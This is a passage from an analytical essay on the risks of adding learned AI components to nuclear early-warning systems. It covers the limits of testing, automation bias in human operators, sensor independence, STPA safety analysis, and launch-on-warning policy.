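Early warning systems operate every day, whereas the SDI's battle management software would not have faced a real attack until war began. This is the most important difference between the 1985 problem and the present one. Engineers could connect a new learned component to real sensors and run it for years without sending its output to anyone who might act on it, then compare its reports with what had happened.

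According to Lin, people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against the truth. After a false alarm of a missile attack, the truth arrives within about half an hour, when nothing explodes. For other errors it may arrive rarely or never:

| Possible error | Opportunities to observe it | What engineers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an attack when there is none | Every day | The false-alarm rate in peacetime |
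| Missing a single launch | Every test firing and space launch | The miss rate for familiar rockets |
| Miscounting a large conventional attack | Some wars | Performance against the missiles used there |
| Missing or misreading a nuclear attack | None | Nothing directly |

Suppose a component examines 10,000 harmless flashes a day for a year and never raises an alarm. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate is below about one in 1.2 million flashes, which at 10,000 flashes a day still allows a false alarm every four months. A longer trial would lower this limit, but nobody could run one long enough to establish a rate so low that nearly every alarm would be real. If 300 rockets were also launched that year and the component detected them all, it would miss at most about one in 100 similar rockets. There would have been no trials with a nuclear attack, so engineers could not rule out any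 miss rate for one.

Peacetime use can measure how often an early-warning system raises false alarms, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Operators also get a chance to repair the component. Parnas thought the SDI's programmers would never have that chance. His argument about testing therefore applies to only part of the problem in early warning, but to nearly all of it in a defence against a large nuclear attack.

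The measured false-alarm rate still applies only to peacetime. Lin notes that nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin without one. By then each side might have moved its missiles, jammed radars and attacked some of the other's satellites. The component's inputs would be unlike its training data, so its false-alarm rate could rise when leaders were most inclined to believe an alarm. Alan Borning had the same worry about people, and training a component on decades of peacetime data would not address it.

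Being able to measure only one of the two errors creates a further danger, because engineers naturally improve what they can measure. Suppose that a component gives each day a score, that scores on peaceful days follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack would produce scores with the same spread around an average of 4. The engineers can see the first curve in their records, but they have to guess the second.

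| Score that triggers an alarm | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 day in 740 | 16 percent |
| 4 | About 1 day in 31,600 | 50 percent |

After a few embarrassing false alarms, the engineers raise the threshold from 3 to 4. This makes false alarms about 43 times rarer but triples the chance of missing an attack. The records show only the drop in false alarms.

Retraining on each false alarm can have the same effect without anyone deciding to change the threshold, because each new example trains the component to treat something resembling an attack as harmless. Engineers can guard against this by running a fixed set of simulated attacks after every change and counting how many the component still detects. This would show whether it had become worse at recognising the simulated attacks, but the engineers would still have to judge how closely those resemble a real one.

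## Can human judgement or system design make up for missing tests?

Parnas assumed that nobody could step in once the SDI's software had begun to fight. In nuclear command, officers judge the warning and a president has to give the order. People caught the computers' errors in 1979 and 1980. Engineers would have less need to prove that the software never makes a mistake if people could always catch its errors, but psychologists have found that people judge differently when a machine is advising them.

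### When people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They had to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that signalled when to respond. It gave no signal for six of the 100 events and wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

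Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't mention, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent. So telling officers that a system is imperfect may not protect them from its errors. Students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly, about 89 compared with 84. An early-warning component might similarly improve officers' average performance but make them more likely to miss an attack it failed to report.

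A second person may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Recent studies of soldiers are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. Counting only the trials in which the algorithm was wrong, the researchers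 estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure may be too high. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the number of easy rounds in which the algorithm gave any advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

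The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Switching more often is sensible if the description is true, but nobody could truthfully describe a component for recognising nuclear attacks that way.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 military personnel in Israel used a close copy of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were reluctant to follow the AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers had supplied the information, but that giving them more detail removed the difference. Shereshevsky warns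 that this is a single study with clear limitations.

It may also be a poor guide to nuclear warning. An officer who distrusts a targeting system can usually decline to strike, and the result is a missed target. A president who distrusts a genuine warning may lose missiles and command posts. Kahn and colleagues cite a case in which distrust killed people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

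Training might help officers find the right level of trust in AI, but a little knowledge could lead them to trust it too much. In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people relied on AI most when they had moderate knowledge and experience of it. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that they trusted AI more in strategic decisions when people kept some control over it. That is reasonable, but in a long chain of command each person might trust the result because they assume someone else is checking it.

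People may also become worse at catching errors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people failed to catch errors more often with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a component raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and officers who are used to its mistakes catch nine out of ten. One false alarm gets past them every 10,000 days, on average. If engineers reduce the false alarms to one in 5,000 days, but the officers come to trust the component and catch only half, one still gets past them every 10,000 days.

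### A leader with no other information

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, so a human is technically in the loop, but the leader has only the machine's own output to judge the recommendation by.

Such a leader can do little to correct the machine. Always accepting its recommendation adds nothing, and always rejecting it makes the warning system useless. The political situation could help the leader judge whether an attack was likely that week, but on any given day it would be the same whether the alarm was true or false. The officers of 1979 could tell that their alarm was false because they had the sensors' own reports.

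Human control therefore depends on what people can see as well as on who gives the order. Existing American rules don't settle this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover programs that analyse intelligence or recommend actions.

### What extra minutes are worth

Sarah Mineiro argued that AI would leave the president more time to think by processing data faster. How much that helps depends on what new information arrives in the time saved. Faster software doesn't change when a missile rises above a radar's horizon. If a faster computer had given Petrov his alarm a minute earlier, he would have had to wait a minute longer for radar to check it.

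The extra time could still be used to telephone a radar station or check whether a test was under way. But when someone at the CSIS debate asked how to counter automation bias under time pressure, Mineiro said she had no easy answer and called for more study. Paul Scharre compared the problem to self-driving cars, where he thought it unrealistic to expect a driver at 70 miles an hour to notice in a split second that the automation had failed and take over. The comparison is a little unfair because a president would have minutes, but those minutes help only if someone uses them to question the alarm.

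Designers could build that questioning into the system. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss tools that create "epistemic friction", for example by prompting users to reflect or giving them reasons to doubt a recommendation. This would use some of the time saved by faster processing, but would probably be worth it.

### Independent sensors

An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects reflected radio waves. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from the satellite but doesn't produce a radar echo, and the moon can trigger one from a radar but doesn't look like rocket exhaust. Requiring both to report an attack therefore removes many false alarms, even ones nobody has thought of.

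Requiring two sensors to agree makes the system miss more real attacks. If each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, both detect only about 90 percent (0.95²). Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. In a war, the enemy might destroy the satellites or jam the radars, and commanders would then have to trust a single sensor or have no warning.

A learned component can take away this independence. If engineers feed both sensors into one network, a fault in the network can affect everything that officers see. Even two separate networks will share some mistakes if engineers train them on the same simulated attacks. It would be safer to give each sensor its own component and training data, and to show officers the two results separately.

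### Simple checks and a fallback

Ordinary code around a learned component can block absurd alarms, such as one for a missile travelling impossibly fast, before they reach an officer, but it can't stop plausible false alarms. The exercise data of 1979 would have passed any check for realism. Checks can also reject a real attack. For example, a rule that accepts only warheads coasting along a smooth path will reject one that manoeuvres.

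Another precaution is to keep the older, conventional software running as a fallback. This works well if the learned component crashes, but if it is confidently wrong, somebody has to notice before switching. The benefit also depends on how engineers combine the two programs:

| Arrangement | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Either program can raise an alarm | One may catch an attack that the other misses | Officers receive the false alarms of both |
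| Both programs must agree | Fewer false alarms | An error in either one can hide an attack |
| Only the older program can raise an alarm, and the learned component comments on it | No more alarms than before | Officers may believe a wrong comment |

The last arrangement is the most cautious and would be a sensible way to start. But it gives up much of the possible benefit, because the learned component could never report an attack that the older program had missed.

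### Leveson's analysis of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who worked with John Knight to compare 27 versions of a program, thinks that engineers pay too much attention to parts that fail. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that a system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. For example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander sent brief signals when its legs unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated them as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while it was still in the air. The same problem affects the Eastport panel's plan to test a defence by testing its parts, unless the parts are truly independent.

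Leveson's method, called STPA, looks for such interactions before they cause an accident. In outline, analysts:

1. name the event they want to prevent, such as an accidental launch;
2. draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people, and what information comes back;
3. ask when each command would be dangerous;
4. work out how those circumstances could arise, and change the design to prevent them.

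In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used the method on the American missile-defence system. The analysts published examples based on a fictional version of it. They looked at a command called "Fire Enable", which prepares a launch station to accept orders to fire, and found several ways in which it could take effect without a real threat:

- Operators could choose when the software should stop treating an old track as active. If they switched off all the criteria, tracks would stay active indefinitely, and someone who then entered "Weapons Free" by mistake would enable the launch station with no threat present.
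- When a launch station changed from simulated interceptors to live ones, there was a short delay before the main computer knew. A test command sent in that interval could reach the live station.
- "Fire Enable" and "Fire Disable" travelled by different channels. If a target turned out to be friendly, a delay could make the two commands arrive in the wrong order and leave the station enabled.

The first two can happen without any part breaking, and the second resembles the way test data got into NORAD's live system. The analysts found all this without a war or even a flight test. Of the design remedies, this kind of analysis comes closest to replacing the missing tests, at least for mistakes in how the parts interact.

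But STPA doesn't produce a probability of failure, and analysts can't use it to find out what an enemy's decoys look like. It also works less well on learned components. Analysts can specify that a component must never report an attack when there is none, but they can't trace all the ways its millions of parameters might cause a false report.

Leveson wants to keep AI out of nuclear command and use as little software as possible. She credits conservative engineering, which kept software out of critical functions, with preventing catastrophes in the past. That explanation fits the mechanical locks on nuclear weapons better than it fits early warning, which already depended on very large programs in 1979.

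### Rules written before the crisis

A well-designed system can still fail if nobody has decided who may act on its warnings. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of an air base in Virginia that detected drones overhead on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Nobody at the base could establish what the drones were for or had the authority to act. The following month, an attack drone reached American soldiers in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning, and killed three of them without anyone firing at it.

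Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write and rehearse the rules for Golden Dome's space-based weapons long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns the public of incoming missiles. A radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds without anyone's approval, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

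This is good advice for any automatic defence. People can argue about a rule in peacetime, when they have months instead of seconds, and test it in exercises. Written rules also show who is responsible for them.

However, the Israeli system has two advantages that a nuclear one would lack. A false public warning sends people to shelters and can cause injuries, but it doesn't kill anyone on the other side. Israel has also had thousands of real launches to learn from. Golden Dome's operators would have to rehearse mostly against simulated attacks, so their training would reproduce any mistakes in the simulator. Rules written in advance are also a specification, so they can leave out the situation that occurs, as the checklists of June 1980 did.

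### Lin's tests for a safer use

Lin gives six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky. He doesn't turn them into a score, because they measure different things, but he thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. He offers predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a part will fail, as an example of a low-stakes use. Attack assessment does much worse:

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Attack assessment |
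|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually, since the main cost is an unnecessary repair or a late one | No, a mistake could start a nuclear war |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes, for aircraft and machinery | Only for parts of the task, such as recognising objects |
| People have time to review the result | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| People can check the result against the truth | Yes, by inspecting the part | For false alarms, but not for a real nuclear attack in peacetime |
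| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, technicians can return to a fixed schedule | Only if officers keep the older software and the sensors' own reports |
| Something else can prevent the worst result | Yes, regular inspections | People can reject the warning, but nobody can call back a missile |

Even maintenance software is not entirely safe. If it wrongly approves the same worn part in every missile, many could fail together, so technicians should keep inspecting a random sample. Lin's list works best for identifying easy cases, and attack assessment is not one of them. Counting the conditions that attack assessment meets could mislead, because good design might let it meet the last two, but that would not make up for failing the first.

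### Relying less on launch on warning

All these remedies are meant to make the warning more trustworthy, but a government can also change its plans so that less depends on the warning. It might plan to launch on warning because an attack could destroy its land-based missiles in their silos. If it instead planned to wait until warheads had exploded, it would probably recognize a false alarm before launching, because nothing would explode.

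A policy of waiting could bring the warning system's required reliability within reach of testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government wants the chance of launching by mistake to be no more than about 1 percent per century. If its leaders would launch on one false alarm in ten, it can accept only one false alarm every 1,000 years. If waiting reduced that to one in 1,000, it could accept one every ten years. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 years without a false alarm to demonstrate the first rate at 95 percent confidence, but only about 30 years to demonstrate the second. The policy would have the same effect whether the false alarms came from a learned component, a faulty chip or a radar echo from the moon.

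Lin points out that a country could go further and give up its silo missiles, which would remove the need to launch them early. He leaves open whether the United States should do so.

There are serious objections both to keeping the missiles in their silos during an attack and to giving up the silos altogether. If an enemy believes the missiles won't be launched during an attack, it has more reason to try to destroy them. Destroying the silos would also take hundreds of warheads, and if there were no silos, an attacker could concentrate on a few submarine bases, bomber bases and command posts. An attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications might prevent any retaliation, so waiting is safe only if the order to retaliate can still get through.

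Some strategists might argue that a threat is more convincing if the response is quick and hard to stop. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated nuclear threats give this some support. But one of the two experiments in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) surveyed about 1,060 members of the British public, whose reactions are weak evidence of how a government would behave.

The usual answer to the first objection is that submarines could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every silo. That holds only while submarines can hide. If AI made it possible to find them, as Shanahan fears, leaders might feel more pressure to launch on warning at the same time as AI was becoming part of the warning system.

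A government could compromise by keeping the ability to launch on warning but no longer planning to depend on it. An attacker still could not be sure that the missiles would stay in their silos, and the SDI's defenders had valued that kind of doubt. But some danger would remain, because a leader who could still launch on warning might respond to a false alarm.
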